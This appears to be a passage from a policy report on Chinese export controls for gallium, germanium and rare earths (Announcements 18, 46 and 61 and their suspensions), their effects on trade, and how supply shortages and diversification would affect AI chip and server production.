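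MOFCOM's *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2024 No. 46* (2024), usually called Announcement 46, followed on December 3, 2024, a day after Washington announced new restrictions on chip sales to China. It has two clauses:

1. China prohibits exports of any dual-use item to US military users or for military uses.
2. In principle, China does not permit exports of gallium, germanium, antimony or superhard materials (such as synthetic diamond) to the United States, and it checks graphite exports more strictly.

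The first clause of Announcement 46 has no list of products, so its reach grows whenever China classifies something new as dual-use. The announcement doesn't define a military user either, so a company that sells most of its chips to civilian buyers and a few to the Pentagon can't tell whether it counts as one. The announcement also makes companies in any country liable if they break these rules by passing Chinese goods on to an American buyer.

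In February 2025 China began requiring export licenses for certain tungsten, tellurium, bismuth, molybdenum and indium products. Tungsten and molybdenum are used in chips, and indium is used in optical lasers.

### Seven rare earths in April 2025

China had long required an ordinary export license for rare earths. On April 4, 2025, as President Trump was raising tariffs, it also placed seven of them under dual-use licensing, effective immediately. MOFCOM's *Announcement No.18 of 2025* (2025) covers samarium, gadolinium, terbium, dysprosium, lutetium, scandium and yttrium. For each element, it lists the metal, certain alloys, the oxide and other compounds, and sputtering targets, the slabs that supply atoms for coating wafers in a fab.

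Neodymium magnets need an export license only if they contain terbium or dysprosium. Announcement 18 sets no minimum content, so even a small amount of either metal triggers the requirement. Neodymium itself is not on the list, so the rule doesn't apply to a hard-drive magnet made without heavy rare earths.

Exporters need licenses to ship dysprosium oxide, which is used in ceramic capacitors, and yttrium oxide, which coats the walls of etching chambers. Finished capacitors and motors aren't on the list. As with gallium, the controls apply mostly to materials, so they put more pressure on component makers in Japan, Europe and the United States than on their competitors in China.

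### The October 2025 package

On October 9, 2025, China announced six more measures. Announcements 55 to 58 cover superhard materials, lithium batteries and synthetic graphite, rare earth equipment and raw materials, and five additional rare earths. Two of those five matter to AI hardware. Erbium is used in fiber-optic amplifiers, and holmium is an additive in ceramic capacitors. MOFCOM's *商务部公告2025第62号* (2025), or Announcement 62, controls rare earth technology.

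MOFCOM's *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025), or Announcement 61, goes furthest because it applies to companies outside mainland China, including those in Taiwan and Hong Kong. They would need MOFCOM's permission to ship a listed item from one foreign country to another in any of these cases:

- Someone made the item abroad, and the listed Chinese rare earths in it account for at least 0.1% of its value.
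- Someone made it abroad with Chinese technology for mining, separating or recycling rare earths, or for making the metals or magnets. There is no minimum content in this case.
- The item itself came from China.

The listed items include magnets that contain terbium or dysprosium, and "parts, components, and modules" that contain such magnets. Each seller would have to declare to the next buyer what percentage of the product's value comes from the controlled Chinese rare earths. Many manufacturers would find that percentage hard to calculate, for the same reason they can't trace their metals to Kachin.

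Under Announcement 61, MOFCOM would in principle refuse applications for military users, companies on its lists, and subsidiaries at least 50% owned by a listed company. It would decide case by case on items for developing or making logic chips at 14 nanometers or smaller, or memory chips with 256 or more layers. The same review would apply to equipment and materials for making those chips, and to AI research with potential military uses. Chipmakers first mass-produced 14-nanometer chips more than a decade ago, so the rule covers practically every current AI accelerator. The announcement gives no criteria for approval in case-by-case reviews.

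Hardly any of the package took effect. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) found that some provisions applied immediately, others were due to start on November 8, and the rules for foreign-made products were due to start on December 1. After Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea, China suspended all six announcements on November 7 through MOFCOM's *商务部、海关总署公告2025年第70号* (2025). Nobody has yet had to apply the 0.1% threshold to a product.

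### What is in force in December 2026

| Measure | What it restricts | Status on December 5, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gallium and germanium licensing (August 2023) | 14 products, to all countries | In force |
| Announcement 46, clause 1 (December 2024) | All dual-use items for US military users or military uses | In force |
| Announcement 46, clause 2 (December 2024) | Gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States; stricter graphite checks | Suspended through January 27, 2027 |
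| Licensing of tungsten, indium and three other metals (February 2025) | Certain products, to all countries | In force |
| Announcement 18 (April 2025) | Seven rare earths and some magnets, to all countries | In force |
| October 2025 package | Foreign-made goods, five more rare earths, technology, batteries and other items | Suspended through January 10, 2027 |

Both suspensions were originally due to end in November 2026. On November 9, China extended the suspension of the October package until January, and MOFCOM gave no details beyond the new date, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). MOFCOM's *商务部公告2025年第72号* (2025) had suspended the second clause of Announcement 46 until November 27, and Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026) reported the two-month extension. The ban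 on sales to the US military remains in force, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

The short extensions are tied to trade talks. The US-China tariff truce also expires on January 10, and in late November Washington announced plans for new tariffs, including 20% on China. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, quoted in Alaska Native News' *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), called the latest extension a pause in restrictions specific to the United States, "not an elimination of China’s export-control regime". Unless China acts again, Announcement 61 will take effect on January 11, according to Global Trade Alert's *China*.

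China has also added restrictions during the truce. On June 22, 2026, it put ten American companies on its control list, including MP Materials, which runs the Mountain Pass rare earth mine in California (Kok, 2026, *China moves against US rare earth, defence firms in ‘calibrated’ response*). SMM's *China Hits Back* identifies the measure as MOFCOM's Announcement 23 of 2026 and also names USA Rare Earth, another American rare earth company. It describes the move as retaliation after the Pentagon added companies to its list of Chinese military firms two weeks earlier. The same day, China restricted another 46 companies' access to government contracts (Seth, 2026, *US-China rare earth clash 2.0*).

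SMM considers the listing largely symbolic for China's magnet exports, but expects it to cause delays and higher costs for American rare earth projects. Listed companies can't buy controlled Chinese materials without special approval. If Announcement 61 took effect, MOFCOM would in principle also refuse to let foreign suppliers send these companies items covered by the announcement.

Japan has faced tighter restrictions since January 2026. In February, MOFCOM put 20 Japanese entities, including Subaru and Mitsubishi Materials, on its watchlist, saying it could not verify the end users and uses of dual-use exports.

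### What the controls have done to trade

New licensing rules have twice stopped or sharply reduced exports for about two months. In July 2023, the last month before gallium needed a license, China exported 7.58 tonnes of gallium products, almost five times as much as in June, according to the Global Times. In August it exported none. On September 21, China's commerce ministry said it had approved some applications (Xinhua, 2023). Buyers who had stocked up in July could draw on their stocks, so the halt did less harm than the August figure alone would suggest.

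Rare earth exports fell steeply in April and May 2025 and began to recover in June. SunSirs (2026), a commodity data company, credits the recovery to agreements between China, the United States and Europe. A nine-week review would by itself also have caused a drop of about this length, even if MOFCOM had meant to approve every application. Either way, the delay hurt carmakers that stopped production for lack of magnets.

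Total rare earth exports are a poor measure of the April controls' effect because most of the tonnage is light rare earths, which the controls don't cover. Exports of dysprosium and terbium could fall sharply without showing up in the total. China exported 62,585 tonnes of rare earths in 2025, 12.9% more than the year before and the most since 2014. In the first ten months of 2026 the volume fell by 8.7%, according to the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ's *Китай сократил экспорт редкоземельных металлов на 8,7%* (2026). But exports in October were worth $82 million, 45% more than a year earlier, according to Global Times' *China's foreign trade rises 20% in first 10 months of 2026* (2026). Higher prices or a shift toward more expensive elements could explain the difference.

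China's magnet exports reached a record in the first half of 2026 while it held back deliveries to the United States and Japan, according to Hsiao (2026), in *China's magnet exports hit record highs*. Figures for individual countries are therefore more informative than the total.

| Chinese exports in August 2026 | Amount | Change from August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Magnets to the United States | 512 tonnes | −13% |
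| Magnets to Japan | 212 tonnes | −17% |
| Rare earth compounds to Japan | Not given | −48% |
| Unwrought tungsten to Japan | Not given | −95% |

The US figure comes from MiningMX's *China rare earth exports to US fall ahead of summit* (2026), and the others from China Economic Review's *Japan’s rare earth imports see continued decline as China’s trade limits continue* (2026). A general shortage of magnets in China can't explain these declines if exports to the rest of the world were growing. Weak demand could explain a fall of 13%, particularly since the figure includes magnets that need no license, but it is much less likely to explain a 95% drop in tungsten.

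Licensing also makes prices higher outside China than inside, because foreign buyers compete for the little that is exported while the rest stays on the Chinese market. In late March 2025, dysprosium oxide cost about $230 a kilogram in China and terbium oxide about $900. By early May, a month after the controls began, Argus put European prices at about $850 and $3,000. The USGS averages for 2025, $239 and $1,010, are close to the Chinese prices and so understate what many buyers elsewhere paid. Germanium prices also rose sharply between 2023 and 2025, but the closure of the Tennessee zinc mine makes it hard to say how much of the increase China's controls caused.

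The best evidence of rerouting is for antimony, which clause 2 of Announcement 46 banned along with gallium and germanium. Reuters found that the United States imported 3,834 tonnes of antimony oxides from Thailand and Mexico between December 2024 and April 2025, about as much as in the previous three years combined. Both countries mine little antimony, and China's exports to them had risen sharply. Gallium would be easier to reroute because American buyers need only about 19 tonnes a year, roughly one truckload. MOFCOM can punish the middlemen under the ban on resale, but it has to find them first. Rerouting probably softened the ban's effect on supply, but at higher prices.

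### A chip-tool maker orders motors

When an American company that makes etching machines orders electric motors whose magnets contain Chinese terbium, the rules that apply depend on where the supplier builds the motors.

| Where the motor is built | Today | If the October 2025 package took effect |
|---|---|---|
| China | Probably no license, since Announcement 18 lists magnets but not motors | Probably still none for a direct shipment, but a license to re-export the motor from a third country |
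| Japan, with Chinese magnets | A license to send the magnets to Japan | The same license, and often a second one to send the motor to the United States |
| United States, with Chinese magnets | A license to send the magnets to the United States | The same license, and often a second one if anyone later exports the motor |

Today the Japanese motor maker has to tell the Chinese magnet exporter what the magnets are for, and promise not to pass them on without permission. The regulation doesn't specify whether selling a motor with the magnets inside breaks that promise. A cautious supplier would name the American customer in the application. MOFCOM would have to reject the application if it considered that customer a military user, because clause 1 of Announcement 46 is still in force.

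If the suspension lapsed, the motor would count as a component that contains a listed magnet. Say it costs $4,000 and has 300 grams of magnets that are 1% terbium, or 3 grams of terbium. At $1,010 a kilogram, the 2025 average for the oxide, the terbium is worth about $3:

3 / 4,000 = 0.08%

This is below the 0.1% threshold. At the European price of May 2025, the same 3 grams of terbium would be worth $9, or 0.23% of the motor's value, so the Japanese company would need a license. Announcement 61 doesn't specify which price to use. If the company had made the motor with Chinese magnet technology, it would need a license regardless of the terbium's value.

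If the applicant filed on January 11, MOFCOM could take until the second half of March to decide, allowing for the Lunar New Year holiday. If the application involved an etching machine for advanced chips, MOFCOM would review it case by case and might not approve it.

The finished machine would probably fall below the threshold. A $5 million machine with a hundred of these motors would contain $300 to $900 worth of terbium, less than 0.02% of its price. But a spare motor shipped separately to a fab in Taiwan could still need a license, so the rule could delay repairs. An anonymous source quoted by the newsletter Geopolitechs said that ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced lithography machines, was preparing for disruption in October 2025 and lobbying the Dutch and American governments for alternatives.

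## How much damage would a cut in supply do to AI hardware?

When China's licensing rules delayed rare earth exports in spring 2025, some carmakers stopped production, but no chipmaker reported closing a plant. A longer or more complete cut could turn out differently. The damage would depend more on how long stocks last and whether hardware makers can outbid other buyers or switch materials than on how concentrated the supply is.

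### What the concentration index shows

Gallium scores close to the maximum of 10,000 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), which measures market concentration by summing the squares of percentage market shares. China's 99% share alone contributes 9,801 points. Akimitsu applies the same index to other steps in the AI supply chain.

| Step | What Akimitsu counts | Largest share | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|
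| Machines that print the most advanced chips | Companies | 100% (ASML) | About 10,000 |
| Gallium production | Countries | 99% (China) | 9,804 |
| Rare earth processing | Countries | 90% (China) | 8,100 |
| Advanced packaging, which joins processor and memory | Companies | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 |
| High-bandwidth memory | Companies | About 57% | 4,174 |
| Cloud computing | Companies | 63% (top three together) | 1,410 |

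The scores for rare earth processing and packaging are exactly 90², or 8,100, so they include only the leader's share. Akimitsu leaves out small participants that a source reports as one combined total, and calls the result a lower bound. The omission hardly affects the comparison, because even a single rival with the entire remaining 10% would add only 10² = 100 points, bringing the score to 8,200.

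The choice of what to count matters much more. AI models score about 500 when counted by the organizations that develop them, and about 5,500, on provisional 2026 figures, when counted by those organizations' home countries. Part of the gap between cloud computing and rare earths may therefore come from the switch from companies to countries. Rare earths and packaging both score 8,100, but that doesn't mean their buyers have equally few companies to choose from. Akimitsu calls gallium the most concentrated market in the AI supply chain, although lithography scores higher in the same paper.

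Akimitsu also compares how concentrated reserves (ore in the ground), mining and refining are. In every case with data, reserves are the least concentrated and refining is the most.

| Mineral | HHI of reserves | HHI of mining | HHI of refining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | 745 | 1,206 | 2,584 |
| Graphite | 1,833 | 6,114 | 8,649 |
| Cobalt | 2,815 | 5,562 | 6,241 |
| Rare earths | 3,394 | 5,054 | 8,100 |

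Akimitsu concludes that human activity caused most of this concentration and that industrial policy could reduce it. The evidence is weaker for the metals that matter most here, because the rare earth figures combine light and heavy elements, and a country with large reserves of cerium may have almost no dysprosium.

### Why a missing part matters more than an expensive one

If an input makes up a share s of a product's cost and its price rises by a fraction p, the product costs s × p more, provided the manufacturer uses the same amount. The price of tantalum rose 158% in the first half of 2026, and tantalum capacitors usually make up less than 1% of an AI server's cost. Suppose their share is exactly 1% and their price rises as much as the metal's:

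0.01 × 1.58 = 0.0158

The server becomes 1.6% more expensive. On a $300,000 server that is $4,740, which few buyers would notice.

Now suppose each server needs 2,000 of these capacitors, and a factory that normally builds 1,000 servers a month can get only 1.2 million of the 2 million it needs. If nothing else fits, the most it can build is

1,200,000 / 2,000 = 600 servers

The factory loses $120 million a month in sales because it lacks parts that normally cost $1.2 million.

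AI companies usually do well in a general shortage because they can outbid other buyers. In the same example, if the factory earns $30,000 on each server, it could pay an extra $15 for every capacitor, on top of the normal $1.50, before it would be better off leaving the server unfinished. A maker of cheap electronics can't do that, so most of the shortage falls on other buyers. An export ban takes away much of this advantage, because the seller refuses the order whatever the price.

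### How long stocks last

Stock cover is the number of months a buyer could continue without deliveries:

months of cover = inventory / monthly use

If some deliveries still arrive, the buyer divides by the monthly shortfall instead, and the stock lasts longer.

USGS's *Quantifying Potential Effects of China’s Gallium and Germanium Export Restrictions* (2024) put gallium stocks outside China at about 15 tonnes and yearly use there at 169 tonnes, so the stocks would last about one month. Germanium stocks could replace 58% of a year's net supply from China, enough to offset a complete Chinese cut for about seven months.

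The gallium figure is very uncertain because most companies don't publish their inventories and the estimate assumes that Japan and South Korea had met their government stockpiling targets. Under the study's alternative assumptions, the figure ranges from about five days to almost three months. It is also an average for the whole world outside China, but gallium in a Japanese stockpile helps a Taiwanese laser maker only if Japan agrees to sell it. However, the estimate leaves out finished lasers and power chips in warehouses, which could keep server factories running after the metal had run out.

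### What the US Geological Survey's models predict

The 2024 study estimated what the United States would lose if China stopped exporting gallium or germanium for a year. For gallium, it started with China's 2022 net exports of 159 tonnes and subtracted available stocks. It then let the price rise until supply and demand matched. Past data suggest that a 1% higher price reduces gallium use by about 0.53% and increases production by 0.40%, as long as there are idle plants to restart. The study then used an input-output model, which records what each of 405 US industries buys from the others, to estimate how the shortage would spread through the economy.

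| Effect of a complete one-year cut | Gallium | Germanium |
|---|---|---|
| Price outside China | 2.6 times as high | 26% higher |
| Supply outside China | 39.5% lower | 5.5% lower |
| Loss of US GDP | $3.1 billion | $0.4 billion |
| Range under other assumptions | $1.7–8.2 billion | $0.01–1.1 billion |
| Part of the loss due to higher prices | 6.1% | 2.2% |

The gallium loss equals about 0.013% of US GDP, and nearly half of it falls on the semiconductor industry. Cutting off both metals at once would cost $3.4 billion, slightly less than the two separate losses combined, because some factories would reduce output in either case. Higher prices account for very little of the loss. But the model ties the output of gallium-using industries to how much gallium they can get, so this result illustrates the cost-share argument more than it tests it.

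The model's most doubtful assumption is that idle gallium plants in countries such as Germany and Kazakhstan would restart within six months. Partly for this reason, primary production outside China rises in the model from 10 tonnes to 87.5 tonnes in the year of the cut. Actual production outside China was about 9 tonnes in both 2024 and 2025, even though China had introduced licensing and then banned sales to the United States. The plants' owners had less reason to restart them than they would in a complete cut, since China was still licensing exports to other countries. But if none of the idle capacity restarted, supply would fall by 85%, based on the model's figures.

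The estimate of how much buyers respond to price is also imprecise, with a standard error of 0.31, more than half the estimate. Demand might hardly react to price at all, in which case the price would rise far more than 2.6-fold.

For AI hardware, the bigger problem is that the study measures only losses to the American economy. It leaves out devices made abroad that American companies could no longer buy, even though Asian factories make most AI chips and many of the parts around them. It also treats all forms of gallium as interchangeable, although a laser maker can't use crude gallium.

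USGS's *Methodology and Technical Input for the 2025 U.S. List of Critical Minerals* (2025) updated the model with 2023 data and extended it to other minerals. In these scenarios, China cuts off only the United States and stops other countries from passing the material on to it. The table gives the losses in millions of dollars. The industry in the last column includes capacitor makers.

| Mineral | Total loss of US GDP | Loss in semiconductors | Loss in other electronic components |
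|---|---|---|---|
| Terbium | 1,809 | 245 | 148 |
| Dysprosium | 1,624 | 8 | 24 |
| Gallium | 1,418 | 1,346 | 4 |
| Germanium | 805 | 293 | 4 |
| Tungsten | 539 | 6 | 0 |
| Yttrium | 295 | 2 | 10 |

The gallium estimate is less than half the 2024 figure, while the germanium estimate has doubled. The scenarios and the data both changed, so the drop doesn't show that gallium has become safer. A Chinese cut in tantalum supply would cost only $56 million.

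Makers of audio and video equipment would lose the most from a cut in dysprosium supply. Semiconductor companies would lose almost nothing, which fits dysprosium's small role in chips themselves. But most of the ceramic capacitors on a server board are made in Japan and elsewhere in Asia, so damage to those factories hardly shows up in American GDP.

Helium is the clearest example of how a model of the US economy can miss harm to chipmakers abroad. The update finds that losing foreign helium would slightly benefit the American economy, because the United States produces its own and could sell it at a higher price. The war with Iran later cut Taiwan's chipmakers off from their main helium supplier.

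### Neon in 2022

Neon makes up most of the gas in the deep-ultraviolet lasers that print many of a chip's layers. Ukrainian companies purified crude neon, much of which came from Russian steelworks. When Russia invaded in February 2022, the two main Ukrainian producers, Ingas in Mariupol and Cryoin in Odesa, stopped work. Reuters estimated at the time that they had made 45% to 54% of the world's chip-grade neon.

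Neon prices rose several-fold, but no major chipmaker reported closing a plant for lack of neon. World chip sales reached a record of about $574 billion in 2022. However, sales are an imperfect measure of output, and demand for phones and personal computers weakened in the second half of the year, which made the neon shortage easier to manage.

The industry had also had a warning when neon prices jumped after Russia seized Crimea in 2014. Chipmakers responded by holding larger stocks and looking for other suppliers, and laser manufacturers found ways to use less neon and to clean and reuse it. The South Korean memory maker SK Hynix was getting 40% of its neon from domestic producers by October 2022, but it had started working with them before the 2022 invasion. A company that began looking for a new supplier only after the war broke out would have had to rely on its stocks for longer.

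### Helium in 2026

The Iran war cut the world's helium supply by about 30%. A former executive of the gas supplier Air Liquide said in *美伊冲突以来，氦气价格已翻三倍* (2026), a report by the Chinese financial news agency Cailian Press, that the spot price had tripled by October 2026. Helium was trading at $600 to $1,200 per thousand cubic feet, below an earlier peak of more than $2,000.

American helium exports had risen 70% since the war began, and suppliers were drawing on gas stored in underground caverns. Part of Qatar's production had restarted, but shipments were still far below normal. Qatar has said that its main gas complex needs at least three years to recover fully. The Federal Helium Reserve was no longer available because the US government had sold it in 2024, as Marketplace notes.

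The president of the American chipmaker Polar Semiconductor told Cailian Press's source that 40% to 50% of the machines in a chip factory use helium, and that all the equipment would have to stop without it. But SK Hynix said in March that its stocks and varied suppliers left "almost no chance" of an effect. No plant closure has been reported so far. Chipmakers can capture and purify some used helium, but they publish too little to show how much recycling helped. No one has measured how many chips the industry would have made with normal supplies.

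| | Neon, 2022 | Helium, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Supply lost | About half of chip-grade neon | About 30% of all helium |
| Price | Several times higher | Spot price tripled by October |
| Stocks | Chipmakers had built them up after 2014 | Caverns held over a year of the chip industry's needs |
| Recycling | Reduced the amount lasers needed | Possible, but of unknown size |
| Chip output | Record sales, no reported closures | No reported closures |

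### What the two wars imply for gallium

The helium shortage offers a rough check on the USGS price estimate. If use had fallen by the full 30% while the price tripled, then demand would respond to price with a strength of

ln(0.70) / ln(3) ≈ −0.32

This response is weaker than the −0.53 that USGS assumed for gallium. If gallium demand responded to price as weakly as helium demand did, a 39.5% shortage would make the metal about 4.7 times as expensive instead of 2.6 times. The helium estimate has two biases that are hard to remove. American gas and cavern stocks replaced some of the lost helium, so the true response may be even weaker. But buyers with long contracts pay less than the spot price, which biases the estimate in the other direction.

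The model probably overestimates the damage to AI companies, because it assumes that American users lose the same percentage of their supply as everyone else outside China. In 2026 chipmakers lost much less than 30%, because they could outbid party suppliers and most industrial users. A gallium shortage could push the price higher than USGS predicts and still do less damage to AI companies.

How much material chip companies could gain by outbidding other buyers depends on who else uses it. They could outbid many buyers for helium because most of it goes to lower-value uses. However, chip companies already took most of the world's purified neon, and semiconductor products use most of the gallium outside China. An AI laser maker could still outbid a company that makes cheap LED lamps, but there would be less gallium to gain this way.

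The wars also differ from a Chinese export ban. Russia and Iran cut off the gas for everyone, and no government was targeting chipmakers in particular. China can choose which buyers to refuse and can act against middlemen who supply those it refuses.

### Is the risk overstated?

Skeptics can argue first that the quantities are small. The United States uses about 19 tonnes of gallium metal a year. At China's October 2024 price of $420 a kilogram, a full year's supply would cost about $8 million, which is very little for the companies that build AI data centers. Even at several times that price, a stockpile would be a cheap way to protect against a cut in supply. Such small amounts are also easy to smuggle, and antimony seems to have reached the United States through Thailand and Mexico despite China's ban.

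Manufacturers can often use less of a metal even when they can't replace it. Akimitsu reports that rare earth use per unit has fallen nearly 30% since 2010. The US Energy Department estimates that if the price doubled, the heavy rare earth content of certain magnets would fall by about 43%. Some AI parts also have alternatives. Server power supplies can return to silicon transistors, though these waste more heat, and aluminum capacitors can replace some tantalum ones. The evidence so far also supports the skeptics. The price of dysprosium fell slightly during the months when most of the Kachin mines were idle, and chip production continued through two wars.

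The need for purity limits smuggling more for some materials than for others. Smugglers can sell crude gallium because refineries outside China can purify it. In 2022 those refineries could process about 165 tonnes a year, nearly as much as the world outside China used. A cut in supply would leave them short of crude gallium, which almost nobody outside China makes. A chip factory has no comparable way to purify a contaminated cylinder of process gas.

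Slow approval of new suppliers is a more general problem. A trace contaminant may go unnoticed until someone tests the finished chips. An advanced wafer spends about three months in the factory, so a thorough trial of a new material takes at least that long, and a cautious customer will want to test more than one batch. Stocks of a month or two don't cover that delay. Barrot and Sauvagnat, whose 2016 study of natural disasters Akimitsu cites, found that a damaged supplier hurt its customers most when it made something specialized and hard to replace.

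The strongest reason for concern is that China could cut off several materials together, because a broad cut removes substitutes. Molybdenum can replace tungsten in some chip contacts, and indium phosphide lasers can replace gallium arsenide ones in some links, but China already requires export licenses for certain molybdenum and indium products as well as for tungsten and gallium. The losses from separate shortages don't multiply. If a server factory can get 60% of its capacitors and 80% of its lasers, it can build 60% of its usual output, because the scarcest part sets the limit. This agrees with the USGS result for gallium and germanium.

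A cut in one country's supply can also lead another country to restrict its exports. Hsiao (2026), in *China's temporary helium export ban signals fears*, reports that China temporarily banned helium exports on July 10, 2026, to protect its own supply, and reads the ban as a sign that Beijing expected the shortage from the Middle East to last. Buyers who had turned to China after losing Qatari helium would have lost their replacement supply.

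The skeptics have the stronger argument about a cut that affects one material for a few months. They have much less evidence about a years-long Chinese ban on several materials, because nothing like it has happened.

### Which cuts would hurt most?

The ranking below assumes that, for each material, the source most likely to fail stops completely while all others continue. That source is China for gallium, germanium, tungsten and the heavy rare earths, Qatar for helium, and eastern Congo for tantalum. A rank of 1 means the most harm to AI chip and server production. The 2025 USGS model covers all six materials, but it estimates losses to the American economy, not to AI hardware, so the order is a judgment based on evidence about stocks, substitutes and past shortages.

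| Material | Within three months | Within three years | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tantalum | 1 | 5 | Capacitors are already scarce, but new mines and factories can open |
| Gallium | 2 | 2 | Stocks are small, and other countries make almost none |
| Heavy rare earths | 3 | 1 | Little is needed at first, but replacements are poor and separation is slow to build |
| Tungsten | 4 | 4 | Every advanced fab uses it, but chips take a small part of a large market |
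| Helium | 5 | 3 | Stored gas protects chipmakers for a time, but Qatar needs years to recover |
| Germanium | 6 | 6 | Stocks are larger, and several countries produce it |

Tantalum ranks first for short-term damage because it is the only material on the list whose shortage has reportedly left AI servers unfinished. Customers were already waiting 40 to 52 weeks for tantalum capacitors in 2026. Turning ore into capacitors takes months, so a mine closure would not immediately reduce deliveries, but worried buyers would start hoarding at once. Over three years, high prices would lead other miners to produce tantalum, and capacitor makers could finish new production lines.

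Gallium ranks high in both columns. Stocks of the metal cover only a month, though finished parts and silicon power chips would soften the early effects. Lasers would probably be a harder problem than power supplies. By the third year, some alumina refineries could have installed equipment to recover gallium, which is the main reason it ranks below the heavy rare earths.

Capacitor makers need so little dysprosium, holmium and yttrium that they could get through the first months by drawing on stocks and outbidding other buyers. A long cut would also slow the construction of new fabs, because chipmaking machines need these metals too. Losing only the Kachin mines would do much less harm than China refusing to export, because China also has its own mines.

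Helium moves up the ranking over three years because cavern stocks run down while demand for chips grows. It stays below gallium because about 70% of the world's supply would remain and chipmakers can outbid most other users. Tungsten could plausibly rank higher. Akimitsu names tungsten and rare earth processing as the two mineral supplies that engineers can't quickly work around, and China's exports of unwrought tungsten to Japan were down 95% in August 2026. But world mines produced about 85,000 tonnes in 2025, more than a fifth of it outside China, and chip contacts need only a tiny part of that.

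A cut in germanium supply would do the least damage because about seven months of stocks would cover the early period and fiber makers could use pure silica cores instead, though these cost more. Chipmakers would find it harder to replace germanium in transistors, but they use very little and could pay far more for it than makers of fiber or infrared lenses can.

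## How quickly can supply move to other countries?

Japan has been trying to reduce its reliance on Chinese rare earths for longer than any other country. In 2010 China held back rare earth shipments to Japan during a dispute over islands. The embargo largely failed because of smuggling, according to *Unpacking the Department of Defense and MP Materials Critical Minerals Partnership* (Wu, 2025), but Japan still wanted another supplier. In 2011 it agreed to invest $250 million in Lynas, an Australian mining company. China's share of Japan's rare earth imports fell from about 90% to about 60% over the next decade. Almost all of the decline was in light rare earths, though, and Lynas did not produce an oxide of dysprosium, a heavy rare earth, until May 2025.

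The last step went faster than those 14 years suggest. Lynas already had a mine and a refinery when Japanese investors paid for heavy rare earth work in 2023, and it produced its first oxide about two years later. MP Materials, which owns the Mountain Pass mine in California, has taken longer. It received its first Pentagon funding for heavy rare earths in 2022. According to *What MP Materials (MP) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call* (Griffin, 2026), its first separation circuits were running by November 2026, and it expected commercial output before the end of the year. Adding heavy rare earths to an existing refinery therefore seems to take two to five years. A company that also has to open a mine needs longer.

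### What each remedy adds, and when

A stockpile helps from the first day of a supply cut if it was filled beforehand. A 2025 US law gave the Pentagon $2 billion for mineral stockpiles, and in February 2026 Washington announced Project Vault, a reserve for manufacturers backed by a $10 billion government loan. Both are buying late, which raises the cost. Dysprosium oxide delivered to North America cost $2,100 a kilogram at the end of May 2026, according to S&P Global. At that price, 100 tonnes would cost $210 million, compared with $24 million at the 2025 average of $239 a kilogram, which is close to the price inside China. China also licenses these exports by end user, so it can refuse to fill a rival's stockpile.

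Gallium and germanium recovery can start within one to three years, because owners only have to add equipment to an existing alumina refinery or zinc smelter. Rare earth separation plants take longer to build and are harder to run. MP Materials' chief operating officer warned that a minor disruption in the separation circuits can have effects for several weeks.

A separation plant also needs suitable concentrate. MP plans to make 200 tonnes of dysprosium and terbium a year. In 2025 its mine produced concentrate containing 50,692 tonnes of rare earth oxides. If 0.1% of that were dysprosium and terbium, the mine could supply about 50 tonnes, a quarter of the target. That percentage is a generous assumption for bastnaesite. MP has said it will also buy material from others, according to Kitco's *MP Materials quarterly loss widens after halting sales to Chinese customers* (2025). But Myanmar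 and China mine most of the ore that is rich in these two metals, and Chinese refineries buy nearly all of it.

New clay mines elsewhere would solve this problem most directly, but they are slow to open. Serra Verde, a mine in Brazil with the same type of clay as Kachin, began commercial production in 2024 after more than a decade of preparation. Chinese companies opened mines in Kachin much faster, partly by harming the people living downstream.

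Recycling will add little dysprosium before the late 2030s. The largest future source is electric car motors, and a car sold in 2024 will probably stay on the road for about 15 years. Data centers replace hard drives sooner, but those magnets contain little or no dysprosium. MP has a contract to supply Apple with magnets made from recycled material, starting in 2027. Gallium recycling already works on a large scale, but it relies on scrap from wafer factories, which would soon run short if deliveries of new gallium stopped.

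### Magnets that need less dysprosium

Magnet makers can also reduce demand for dysprosium. The traditional method spreads it through every crystal grain, which wastes most of it because only the edges of the grains need protection.

Grain-boundary diffusion puts the dysprosium only where the magnet needs it. The manufacturer coats a finished magnet with dysprosium or terbium and heats it to roughly 900°C. The thin, neodymium-rich layers between the grains melt at this temperature, while the grains stay solid. Dysprosium travels quickly through the liquid and only slowly into the grains, so it forms a thin shell around each one. For a grain 5 micrometers across with a shell 0.1 micrometers thick, the shell's share of the volume is

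1 − (4.8 / 5)³ ≈ 0.12

The magnet then needs about 12% as much dysprosium as it would if the whole grain had the same concentration. Using less dysprosium also weakens the magnet less. In practice the reduction in dysprosium is smaller, because some of it stays near the magnet's surface or in the layers between grains. The method works best for magnets a few millimeters thick, because dysprosium doesn't travel far enough to treat the middle of a large block.

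MP's magnets need about 60% less heavy rare earth than the company had expected, according to StatementDog's *MP Materials Corp (MP) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*, a summary of MP's February 2026 earnings call. If that holds in mass production, 200 tonnes of heavy rare earths will be enough for two and a half times as many magnets as MP had planned.

Diffusion could leave more dysprosium for the ceramic capacitors in AI servers, although the method doesn't apply to the capacitors themselves. About 94% of the metal goes into magnets, so if magnet makers used 7% less, they would free slightly more than all other users now consume. Magnet makers can adopt diffusion without waiting for a new mine or refinery, so it may be the fastest lasting improvement for AI hardware.

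### Plants outside China

| Plant now operating or starting up | Product | Capacity (tonnes a year) | Output | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lynas, Malaysia | Dysprosium and terbium | 1,500 of mixed heavy feed | Small so far | May 2025 |
| MP Materials, California | Dysprosium and terbium | 200 | First circuits running | Late 2026 |
| STL, Congo | Germanium in concentrate | 30 | 4–5 tonnes in 2025 | October 2023 |

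Older zinc smelters, such as Teck's at Trail in Canada, also recover germanium, but their operators publish no comparable figures. The next table uses the dates companies gave when they announced their projects, and mining projects often run late.

| Announced plant | Product | Planned capacity (tonnes a year) | Planned start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carester, France | Dysprosium and terbium | 600 | Late 2026 |
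| Iluka, Australia | Light and heavy rare earths | 17,500 in total | 2027 |
| Alcoa and partners, Australia | Gallium | 100 | 2026 |
| Metlen, Greece | Gallium | 50 | 2027 |
| Rio Tinto and Indium Corporation, Canada | Gallium | 40 | No date set |
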